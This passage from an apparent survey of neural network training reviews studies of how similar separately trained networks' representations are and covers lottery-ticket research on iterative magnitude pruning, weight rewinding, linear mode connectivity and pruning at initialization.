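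In the early layers, networks were about equally similar to one another whichever labels they had learned. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels were more alike than the memorizing networks, though still well short of identical. The memorizing networks differed from one another as much as they differed from the networks with correct labels, even though they had all memorized the same answers.

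On the training images, the networks within each group gave nearly identical outputs, as their low loss requires. On new images, only the networks trained on correct labels still gave similar outputs. The memorizing networks had evidently found different ways to produce the same answers on the training images. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal the difference between the groups' hidden layers, so the finding of a hidden-layer difference depends on a score that ignores linear changes.

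### Width, accuracy and the correlation of −0.96

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the default number of filters per layer. The average distance within a group fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 as width increased. Before training, it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect arose during training. The researchers always compared a random 128 filters from the final layer, so wide networks could not appear more similar simply because CCA had more filters to combine.

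Groups with smaller distances also had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the distance, which they computed on training images, might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set.

However, width varied at the same time. If widening a network both improves its accuracy and makes different runs more alike, accuracy and distance will correlate even if neither affects the other. The result shows that accuracy and distance change together as this architecture gets wider on CIFAR-10, but not that the more similar of two groups with the same width will be more accurate, or that forcing networks to be similar would improve them. Testing the first claim would require many groups of equal width that differ in some other way, such as the amount of training data. The experiment with shuffled labels held width fixed, and the networks that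 generalized were again more alike, but it had only two conditions, and shuffling the labels changed the task itself.

Learning rate also affects which representation a network learns. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare 200 networks with the same architecture but different seeds and learning rates. The networks' eighth layers formed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. Many of the networks had similar test accuracy, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed these differences. An earlier study had found almost the same clusters by measuring how well the networks tolerated the removal of filters, so the clusters are unlikely to be an artifact of PWCCA.

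### Which layers and directions runs share

PWCCA did no better than guessing when Kornblith and colleagues used it to match layers across image classifiers, so findings based on it need checking with another score. CKA also showed separately trained networks becoming more similar as their layers widened. Their CKA approached 1, and early layers levelled off at smaller widths than later ones. Standard CKA rises with width by chance, which could explain part of this increase but not the effect that Morcos and colleagues found with a fixed number of filters.

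Kornblith and colleagues then compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The two groups had similar early layers but different later layers. Untrained networks were much less similar to either group, so the resemblance in early layers came from training, not just the architecture. Together with the shuffled-label experiment, this suggests that early layers learn features useful for many sets of labels, while later layers depend more on the task.

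Two networks can have a high CKA while sharing only some of a layer's dimensions. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, two CIFAR-10 networks had only about ten dimensions in common, the same as the number of categories. These were mainly the directions of greatest variation, which dominate CKA. This may help explain why CKA approached 1 in wide networks while PWCCA still showed a clear distance between them.

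### Ten seeds of the same language model

Language models trained from different seeds can score about the same while choosing different answers. *PolyPythias* trained models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, and their accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and they were the only runs in which the loss suddenly spiked.

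To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. Agreement with the seed-0 model peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of them. The early peak may reflect a simple strategy that all the runs share, since language models rely heavily on word frequencies before they learn to make more use of context.

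The researchers also trained linear probes to extract seven kinds of information, including parts of speech and named entities. The probes' accuracy followed similar curves across seeds, rising quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then mostly levelling off. The angle between probes from successive checkpoints also followed similar curves, ending at around 20 degrees. This evidence supports the claim that different runs acquire the same kinds of information at a similar pace. *PolyPythias* draws the broader conclusion that representations remain similar across seeds, but each angle compares two checkpoints of one run, so it cannot show whether different runs store that information in the same directions.

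De Varda and colleagues repeated their neuron-matching test on pairs of runs with different seeds, at 29 checkpoints for each of the same five model sizes. The table shows the correlation for the original neurons minus the correlation after a random rotation. A difference of zero would mean that neurons were no more alike across seeds than arbitrary directions.

| Checkpoint | Average difference | 95 per cent confidence interval |
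|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.003 | −0.001 to 0.007 |
| Step 143,000 | 0.014 | 0.010 to 0.018 |

The difference grew at all five sizes, so training makes individual neurons slightly more alike across seeds. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000, when the probes in *PolyPythias* had largely stopped improving. Nearly four-fifths of the run comes after that step, so steady growth would give the same result, and the process may not speed up late in training. De Varda and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the Adam optimizer may be responsible, because it scales each weight's update separately and so treats single neurons differently from mixtures of neurons.

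### Equal accuracy after different histories

Changing the random seed alters many small details of a run at once. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, instead changed the order of two early tasks and tested whether later training removed the effect. Each experiment used pairs of small convolutional networks with identical starting weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then 5 to 9 for another ten, while the other learned the two sets in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

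Mutlu measured the remaining difference as

H = 1 − (CKA of the second convolutional layer + CKA of the first fully connected layer) / 2,

which is zero when both layers have a CKA of 1. A pair counted as matched in behaviour when both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. In the main experiment, 16 of 20 pairs met this criterion within 10,000 steps of common training.

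| Experiment | Pairs measured | Steps of common training | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, when first matched | 16 | Up to 10,000 | 0.139 |
| Longer training | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits, when first matched | 5 | Up to 10,000 | 0.162 |
| ReLU, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.155 |
| Leaky ReLU, lower learning rate | 5 | 50,000 | 0.115 |

In the longer experiment, H was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and had not fallen by step 50,000. It appeared to rise, but five pairs were too few to confirm an increase. The experiment with rotated digits used all ten digits in both early tasks, upright in one and turned by 90 degrees in the other, so the effect does not depend on learning different categories at different times.

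The last two rows show a test of a possible cause. When a ReLU neuron's input is negative, it outputs zero and passes no gradient, so it can stop learning. A leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, so it can continue learning. Using leaky ReLU reduced H in all five pairs, but the average reduction of 0.040 was not significant in a conventional test (p = 0.097). Mutlu treats this as preliminary evidence about the cause.

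The networks contained almost the same information about the digits after either training history. Mutlu froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' accuracies differed by 0.09 percentage points on average. With 50 examples the gap was 0.58 points, so the information was slightly easier to extract after one of the histories.

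However, matching accuracy is a loose definition of matching behaviour. After 10,000 steps, the two groups had average error rates of 1.4 and 1.5 per cent, and paired networks disagreed on 2.7 per cent of images. If these figures refer to the same test images, at most about an eighth of either network's errors were on images that the other also misclassified. In that case, the networks made mostly different mistakes, so they differed in behaviour as well as in their representations.

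None of the controls compares networks that learned the tasks in the same order from differently shuffled batches. Copies of a single run can reach different solutions when their later batches differ, so some of the measured difference may be ordinary variation between runs rather than a lasting effect of task order. Mutlu also cautions that the experiments cover only small networks on simple images, and that CKA at two layers does not fully describe what a network computes.

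### Different representations of the same algorithm

A similarity score has no natural threshold for deciding that two networks work differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set one by comparing each model with altered versions of itself. They change components that do not affect how the model performs a task, so the altered versions should still use the same algorithm. If another model's representations are typically no farther from the original model's than those of the altered versions are, the two models probably share an algorithm.

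Researchers compared small Transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The models used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 models for each. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting models and 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

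Sun and Toneva then tested pretrained models on sentences that require the model to identify which of two people receives an object. Average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task differently. The method can therefore detect a shared algorithm in models of different sizes, even though their activations are not identical. But researchers must already know which components matter for the task, and these tests compared language models of different sizes and families, not models trained from different seeds.

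### Whether two checkpoints respond alike

Two checkpoints can also look similar and then develop differently. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) defines two checkpoints as being in the same training state, for a given intervention and period, if they respond alike when the intervention is made and training continues.

Truong trained one-layer Transformers to add numbers modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. From each of 114 checkpoints in 20 runs, one copy continued as normal. In another, Truong tripled the weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, for 200 steps. Both copies received the same batches. The response was the difference between the logarithms of their test losses after 500 steps. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint with different batches and calculated

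ρ = V / (V + N),

where V is the variance between checkpoints and N is the variance between repetitions from the same checkpoint. The result was 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0095), or 0.93, so a checkpoint's short-term response is highly reproducible. It fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, as random differences between the repetitions accumulated.

Truong then used 15 measurements of the checkpoints' weights, activations and gradients to try to identify which checkpoints would respond alike. Within a run, these measurements helped predict whether a checkpoint would respond more or less than the run's average, beyond what weight size and loss could predict alone. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.33 to 0.46 on seeds left out of the fitting.

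Matching checkpoints from different runs was harder. For each checkpoint, Truong chose the checkpoint from another run that seemed most likely to respond in the same way. Using the 15 measurements as well as weight size and loss to choose matches reduced the average difference in response by 16.1 per cent, compared with using weight size and loss alone. As a control, Truong took the part of the measurements that weight size and loss could not predict and shuffled it between runs. The shuffled measurements still gave a median reduction of 12.9 per cent, and 30 per cent of the shuffles did at least as well as the real measurements. The 16.1 per cent reduction is therefore not good evidence that the measurements identify the same state in different runs.

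The test also does not rule out a weak common signal. When Truong added an artificial signal to the measurements, the test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal estimated in the real data. The study covers only one task, one architecture and one intervention, and Truong analyzed the 15 measurements using some of the same data that had guided their selection. Because each measurement summarizes a single checkpoint, the experiment does not show whether CKA or CCA, which compare two checkpoints' activations on the same inputs, would identify better partners.

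## Sparse subnetworks that can be trained from an early checkpoint

Similarity scores treat a checkpoint as a whole. Another way to study a checkpoint is to delete most of its weights and see whether the rest can be trained to the full network's final accuracy. If they can, a small part of the network at that step was already enough to train to that accuracy.

The idea comes from pruning, in which researchers set a trained network's least important weights to zero. They have known since the 1980s that pruning can remove many of a network's weights with little effect on accuracy. But when they gave the remaining sparse network new random weights and trained it from the start, it usually did worse than the full network. This suggested that networks need the extra weights during training but not afterwards.

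Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the problem lay in the new random weights. They hypothesized that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from its original initial weights, can match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its random initial weights happened to suit its connections.

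### Iterative magnitude pruning

A mask m, a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove, defines a subnetwork. Multiplying the weights by the mask, written m ⊙ w, applies it. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) finds the mask as follows:

1. Initialize the network and set every entry of m to 1.
2. Train for k steps and save the weights as wₖ. In the original version k is 0, so wₖ is the initialization.
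3. Train m ⊙ wₖ to the end of the run.
4. Among the surviving weights, find the 20 per cent with the smallest absolute values and set their mask entries to 0.
5. Return the other survivors to their values in wₖ and repeat from step 3 until the network is small enough.

Each round keeps 80 per cent of the remaining weights, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds. Three rounds leave 51.2 per cent, eight leave 16.8 per cent and fifteen leave 3.5 per cent. To leave a fraction q after n rounds, each round must remove 1 − q^(1/n) of the remaining weights. Every round includes a full training run, so the method takes a lot of compute. Removing about 90 per cent of the weights takes eleven rounds, or 1,760 epochs if each run lasts 160, according to *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). One-shot pruning removes all the unwanted weights after a single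 run, but on small networks it finds larger and less accurate subnetworks than iterative pruning does.

The table shows one round on an invented network with five weights.

| Weight | Initial value | Value at step k | Value after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Kept |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | Removed |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | Kept |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Kept |
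| 5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | Kept |

IMP removes weight 2, which was the largest at the start, because it is the smallest at the end, so the mask contains information from the whole run. If the subnetwork trains successfully from step k, a small part of that checkpoint was enough to complete training. This doesn't show that anyone could have identified that part at step k, or that the checkpoint could already do the task.

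### The original results and their control

Frankle and Carbin first tried the method on LeNet, a small fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each round pruned 20 per cent of the remaining weights (10 per cent in the output layer), which left 21.1 per cent after seven rounds. This subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. Test accuracy was highest with 13.5 per cent of the weights left, at over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. It returned to the full network's level when 3.6 per cent were left.

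The control networks kept each mask but had new random values for the surviving weights. The more weights these networks had lost, the more slowly they learned. Their accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1 per cent of the weights were left, while the winning tickets' accuracy did not fall below it until 2.9 per cent were left. At 21 per cent, networks with their original initial weights trained 2.51 times as fast as those with new ones and ended half a percentage point more accurate. The surviving connections alone therefore could not explain the winning tickets' performance.

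The gains were larger in three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The best subnetworks learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate at their lowest validation loss. In two of the three, moderately pruned networks with new random weights also matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy, so which connections remained also mattered.

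Frankle and Carbin found that a winning ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so winning tickets don't simply start close to their trained values. They conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They had not tested this conjecture, and IMP cannot test it, because a subnetwork that reaches full accuracy when trained alone may not have been responsible for most of the full network's accuracy.

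### Why resetting failed on larger networks

The method failed on deeper networks at the usual learning rate of 0.1. Frankle and Carbin tried VGG-19, with 20 million weights, and ResNet-20, a residual network with 271,000 (they called it ResNet-18, a mistake Frankle later corrected). At 0.1, subnetworks trained from their original initial weights did no better than those given new random ones. At 0.01 the original weights did better, but the lower rate made the full network worse. The best ResNet-20 subnetwork reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.5 per cent for the full network trained at 0.1. Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, closed this gap at a peak rate of 0.03. No setting they tried worked for ResNet-20 at 0.1.

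Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that a pruned network is especially sensitive to noise at the start of training, when a high learning rate makes each wrong step larger. They trained each subnetwork several times with the data in different orders and measured the distance between the final weights. For LeNet, the final weights of winning tickets were 2.8 times closer together than those of randomly pruned networks of the same size. For ResNet-20 at the standard learning rate, where IMP had failed, there was no difference.

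If only the first steps are too noisy, the subnetwork can skip them. The researchers therefore reset the surviving weights to their values at an early checkpoint instead of at initialization, which they called rewinding. For ResNet-20, rewinding to step 500 produced subnetworks more accurate than the full network, with no change to the learning rate. For VGG-19, rewinding to step 100 was enough.

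Rewinding also worked on ImageNet, where resetting to the initialization had reduced accuracy at every level of pruning. The subnetworks in the table matched the full networks' accuracy after one-shot pruning.

| Network | Rewinding point | Share of training completed | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 4 of 90 | 4.4 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 6 of 171 | 3.5 per cent | 70 per cent |
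| SqueezeNet | Epoch 10 of 150 | 6.6 per cent | 50 per cent |

Iterative pruning with rewinding to epoch 6 could remove 80 per cent of ResNet-50's weights. Giving the remaining connections new random weights did no better than resetting them to their initial values. Rewinding too late reduced accuracy in many cases, probably because the subnetwork had too few steps left to recover from the pruning.

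After the rewinding experiments, the revised hypothesis was that the full network contains a small subnetwork that can match it when trained from some step k early in training, where k need not be 0. Frankle and colleagues call such a subnetwork "matching" rather than "winning" because it no longer starts from a lucky random draw. Large networks may still contain suitable subnetworks at initialization that IMP is unable to find. But for the subnetworks IMP does find, something in the first few per cent of training enables them to match the full network, and researchers have since perturbed the weights at the rewinding point to learn what it is.

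### The instability test

Distances between weights are hard to interpret, because a large distance may make no difference to what a network does. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a test of the error between two trained networks:

1. Train a network to step k and make two copies.
2. Train both to the end, each with its own random data order and its own random alterations to the images. Call the final weights w¹ and w².
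3. Mix the two sets of weights in different proportions, αw¹ + (1 − α)w², for 30 values of α from 0 to 1, and measure the error E of each mixture.
4. Compute the error barrier, which is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two networks:

maxₐ E(αw¹ + (1 − α)w²) − (E(w¹) + E(w²)) / 2, where the maximum is over α.

For example, if the copies have errors of 8 and 10 per cent and the worst mixture has 40 per cent, the barrier is 31 percentage points. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues count a network as stable at step k if the barrier between its copies is below 2 percentage points.

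Low error along the whole straight line between two networks' weights is a much stricter condition than equal accuracy. Networks trained from different initial weights can usually be joined by a curved path of low error, but the straight line between them crosses a barrier of higher error. One reason is that their neurons are in different orders, so averaging the weights mixes unrelated features. Copies of a checkpoint start with their neurons in the same order, so a barrier between them shows that further training made their weights diverge in a way that raises the error when they are averaged.

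For every network except LeNet, mixtures of copies made at initialization did no better than guessing. Each of these networks became stable later in training, as the table shows. The right-hand column gives the result for subnetworks that IMP had pruned to a small size.

| Network | Full network stable from | Subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | The start | The start |
| ResNet-20 | Step 2,000 (3 per cent) | Step 500 (0.8 per cent) |
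| VGG-16 | Step 1,000 (1.6 per cent) | Step 1,000 (1.6 per cent) |
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 (20 per cent) | Epoch 5 (5.5 per cent) |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 28 (16 per cent) | Epoch 6 (3.5 per cent) |

These figures use the error on test images. On training images, the full ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested. Copies made later also have less time to separate, which alone could shrink the barrier. To rule this out, the researchers trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a complete run from step k, and the results were the same.

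The middle column is useful in its own right for studying checkpoints. At step 2,000, ResNet-20 still has 97 per cent of its training left, but the order of the remaining data no longer determines which connected region of low error it will end up in. Researchers who combine several trained models into one also want to know whether two sets of weights can be averaged, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes the test for that purpose.

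The right-hand column closely matches the success of rewinding. Subnetworks became stable and reached full accuracy at about the same rewinding step. Lowering the learning rate or adding warmup, which had let ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks succeed from initialization, also made them stable from initialization.

However, the match holds only when between 51.2 and 13.4 per cent of the weights remain for ResNet-20, and between 6.9 and 1.5 per cent for VGG-16. The evidence is also correlational. No experiment made a subnetwork stable while leaving the rest of its training unchanged, so a common cause, such as less damage from early noise, could explain both.

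### Choosing the mask without training first

Rewinding doesn't make training cheaper, since finding the mask requires at least one complete run. Several methods try to choose it before training instead. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared four ways of scoring each weight w:

- **Magnitude** removes the weights with the smallest |w|.
- **SNIP** removes those with the smallest |g · w|, where g is the weight's gradient. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −g · w, so these are the weights whose removal should affect the loss least.
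- **GraSP** multiplies the Hessian by the gradient to get a value h for each weight, and removes the weights with the highest −w · h. Their removal should increase the size of the gradient most, which is meant to help the remaining network learn.
- **SynFlow** uses no data. It makes all weights positive, feeds in an input of ones, and adds up the outputs to get R. It then removes the weights with the smallest |w · ∂R/∂w|, a little at a time over 100 rounds. In a simple network, this score measures the combined strength of all the paths from input to output that pass through the weight.

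The table gives the largest share of weights that each method could remove without reducing accuracy. The last column is for one-shot magnitude pruning after training.

| Network and data | Random | SNIP | SynFlow | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 59 | 59 | 93.1 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 20 | 89.3 | 79 | 96.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | – | No better than random | No better than random | 73.8 |
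| ResNet-50, ImageNet | – | No better than random | No better than random | 67.2 |

Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random positions. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four methods. Giving the surviving weights new random values made no difference either. So the methods had found a good share of weights to remove from each layer, but their choice of individual weights within a layer didn't help. Magnitude pruning behaves this way because standard initialization gives wider layers smaller weights, so removing the smallest weights across the whole network mostly thins out the wide layers. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that neither shuffling nor new values changed the distribution of the surviving weights much for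 any of the four methods.

Shuffling the mask does reduce accuracy when the mask comes from a trained network, or from SNIP, SynFlow or magnitude pruning applied partway through training. Pruning later with these three methods also gives more accurate subnetworks. Information about which individual weights matter therefore seems to develop during training. But these methods matched the full network only when they were applied nearly halfway through training, and sometimes not even then. IMP can use a checkpoint from the first few per cent of training only because it chooses its mask using weights from the end of training.

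In 2020, Haoran You and colleagues identified subnetworks partway through training, after about 20 epochs, and called them Early-Bird tickets. Their method removes whole channels rather than single weights, so their results are not directly comparable with those above. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reported masks for ResNet-20, including masks chosen at initialization, that consistently beat shuffled versions of themselves. If that result holds on larger networks, the earlier failures were due to the scoring rules rather than to a lack of information in untrained weights.

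### Do the original weights matter?

The hypothesis was soon challenged by Zhuang Liu and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that pruned networks train well from new random weights. They removed up to 80 per cent of VGG-19's weights and still matched the full network. Frankle and Carbin got the same result at that level, then pruned further. With warmup, their winning tickets matched the full network until only 1.5 per cent of the weights remained, well past the point where networks with new random weights lost accuracy. Removing most of VGG-19's weights is an easy test because the network has 20 million of them, far more than it needs for ten categories. ResNet-20 has about one seventy-fifth as many, and new random weights failed after much less pruning.

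In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) questioned whether it matters which connections within a layer are kept. They chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting subnetworks on the real data. These did as well as subnetworks whose masks came from real data. Rearranging the connections within each layer did not reduce accuracy either. Both results held for SNIP, GraSP and one-shot lottery tickets reset to their initial weights. The researchers then set the share of weights to keep in each layer by a simple rule and pruned at random. On CIFAR-10, with 95 per cent of VGG-19's weights removed, these random tickets reached 93.42 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.39 per cent for lottery tickets and 93.70 per cent for the full network.

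These tests used standard training on deep networks, where Frankle and Carbin had already found that the original initial weights gave no advantage. They show how narrow the original claim is, but they don't contradict the results on LeNet or those with rewinding. Su and colleagues also found that one existing method, which starts from partly trained weights, passed their checks.

Ma and colleagues asked whether even the successful cases were meaningful, since a subnetwork can easily match a full network that is badly trained. They illustrated this with ResNet-20 trained at a low learning rate of 0.005.

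| Length of training | Full network | Subnetwork, original initial weights | Subnetwork, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 78 epochs, as in the original paper | 88.0 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| 160 epochs | 89.6 | 87.4 | 82.9 |

After the short run, the subnetwork is within a percentage point of the full network, close enough to be taken for a winning ticket. After the longer run, it is 2.2 points behind. When trained for 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reaches 92.3 per cent, well above the results of either run.

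They therefore proposed a stricter definition. A "jackpot" ticket must match the full network at the full network's best settings and clearly beat both new random weights and a small dense network with the same number of weights. None of the networks they tested clearly contained one, though MobileNet on CIFAR-10 came close. Most networks on the small datasets did have a "secondary prize" ticket, which matches the full network only at a learning rate that is not the best for it. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet they found no clear tickets of either kind.

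Ma and colleagues also suggest why the learning rate matters. At a low rate, weights that start large tend to be among the largest at the end. IMP therefore keeps weights whose initial sizes already suit the trained network, so the original values help. At a high rate, initial and final sizes are no longer linked, and the original values lose their advantage. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a winning ticket's weights move far, because a large weight that grows in its original direction moves while staying large.

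Their criticism is strong against claims about initialization but much weaker against rewinding, which they deliberately left out of their definition and which consistently improved accuracy in their experiments.

### Keeping the trained weights, and their signs

In 2020, Renda, Frankle and Carbin introduced learning-rate rewinding, which restarts the learning-rate schedule after each round of pruning but keeps the surviving weights at their trained values instead of rewinding them to an early checkpoint. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, and Learning Rate Rewinding*, found that it outperformed weight rewinding on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and they traced much of the advantage to the signs of the weights. In the five-weight example, weight 3 starts at 0.1 and ends at −0.7. Resetting it to its initial value makes it positive again, so the pruned network has to relearn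 the negative sign with fewer weights.

They proved that this can matter in a very small network, which computes a · max(wx, 0) and must learn max(x, 0). If a is positive and w negative, the neuron is active only when x is negative, where the correct output is zero. Training shrinks the output towards zero, and w never becomes positive. If the network has several inputs but only the first matters, the others sometimes activate the neuron when the first is positive, so the first weight can become positive. Pruning then removes the unneeded inputs. IMP resets the remaining weight to its negative starting value, and the network can no longer learn the function, while learning-rate rewinding keeps the weight's learned positive value. Both methods fail if a starts negative. If all signs are random, IMP fails in three cases out of four and learning-rate rewinding in two.

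The same pattern appeared in ResNets. With learning-rate rewinding, most signs settled in the early rounds, when the network still had many weights, whereas with weight rewinding they kept flipping from round to round. Gadhikar and Burkholz also randomly flipped 30 per cent of the signs in each layer when only a fifth of the weights had been pruned. Both methods recovered on CIFAR-10 but not fully on CIFAR-100, where learning-rate rewinding with the random flips still did better than weight rewinding without them.

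Their most informative test kept the mask and the signs from learning-rate rewinding but returned the weight magnitudes to their earlier values in every round. The pruned network performed as well as it did with learning-rate rewinding, so most of what it needed was in the mask and the signs.

Starting from trained weights gives better results, so early checkpoints are less important for obtaining an accurate sparse network. But these results do not show what an early checkpoint contains, because an experiment that starts each round with fully trained weights cannot test that.

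### Why the procedure works

The leading explanation builds on the instability test. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) summarizes several studies suggesting that IMP succeeds only if the network stays in the same basin, a region of low loss that training leads back to, after each round of pruning and rewinding. Removing a small share of the weights at a time helps keep it there. On this view, a matching subnetwork succeeds less because its initial weights were lucky than because training can return it to a solution the full network found. That would explain why rewinding works only once the subnetwork is stable.

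*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) looks for the ticket in the features a network computes rather than in its individual weights. In its toy models, feature-based rules were best at finding the emerging structure early in training. Weight magnitude became a good guide later, because much of that structure had the largest weights by then. This fits the poor results of magnitude pruning at initialization, although toy models are weak evidence about large networks.

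A matching subnetwork is also not unique. In *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) kept the initial weights and training procedure the same but varied the rule for comparing weights in different layers. The resulting subnetworks had few connections in common and nearly the same accuracy. For ResNet-20 with 89 per cent of the weights removed, three of the rules gave accuracies between 90.6 and 90.9 per cent. Some connections survived under every rule, and these may be the more interesting ones, but a mask from a single run of IMP does not show where the network's ability is located.

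### Practical use and language models

Lottery tickets have not reduced the compute needed for training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that nobody has found a practical way to identify them in advance, though the idea has influenced theories of pruning and sparsity. It quotes Frankle himself as no longer recommending research on them. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) claims better accuracy than IMP from pruning gradually within a single run. This method may well be the better way to produce a sparse network, but it does not test whether a small part of an early checkpoint could be trained to completion on its own.

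Nearly all of the experiments above used image classifiers. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) credits earlier work, including a 2020 study by Brix and colleagues, with finding matching subnetworks in Transformers by rewinding. Cost is a serious obstacle to repeating this on a current language model. Eleven rounds of IMP would cost about $30 million at the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimated for their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Researchers have also applied the hypothesis to BERT after pretraining, with the pretrained weights replacing the early checkpoint. Those results concern what a network needs for fine-tuning and cannot show when in pretraining a suitable subnetwork first appeared.

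## What changes in a network during its first few thousand steps

Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) can find subnetworks of ResNet-20 that match the full network's accuracy if it rewinds their weights to step 500, but not if it resets them to their initial values. Something useful therefore happens in those 500 steps, the first 0.8 per cent of training. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos tried to identify it in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020). They tracked how the network changed during this period, altered its weights at the end of it, and then replaced the period with training on other tasks.

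### The first ten epochs of ResNet-20

A full run on CIFAR-10 lasts 160 epochs, or about 63,000 steps. The table lists the main events, averaged over five seeds. Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy.

| Step | State of the network |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Very large gradients; weights move quickly and many change sign |
| About 200 | Gradients reach their smallest size |
| 400 | Accuracy of 55 per cent |
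| 500 | Gradients have grown again and levelled off |
| 2,000 | Accuracy near 80 per cent |
| End of training | Accuracy of 91.5 per cent |

Until about step 500, the weights also grew quickly, and more and more of them differed in sign from their initial values. Both trends then continued more slowly.

Rewinding to step 500 works well enough, and rewinding to steps after 2,000 brought essentially no further gain. The full network still misclassified 45 per cent of the images at step 400, so a checkpoint can be suitable for rewinding long before the network is good at the task. The curvature of the loss changes over roughly the same period, but we can't tell from timing alone which change matters.

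### Signs and magnitudes

To test which properties of the early weights matter, Frankle and colleagues took subnetworks found by iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), altered one property of their weights at step k, and trained them. If accuracy stays as high as with the unaltered weights, that property was unimportant. If it falls to the level of a subnetwork trained from the initial weights, the alteration removed all the benefit of the first k steps. Pruned networks suit this test because they can match the full network's accuracy, but their accuracy drops more noticeably when they start from poor weights.

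One candidate was the signs of the weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that small pruned networks could train from new random magnitudes as long as the weights kept their signs. Frankle and colleagues tested this on deeper networks by combining the signs from one training step with the magnitudes from another. The table shows both combinations for the four weights that survived pruning in the earlier example.

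| Weight | Initial value | Value at step k | Signs from step k, initial magnitudes | Initial signs, magnitudes from step k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

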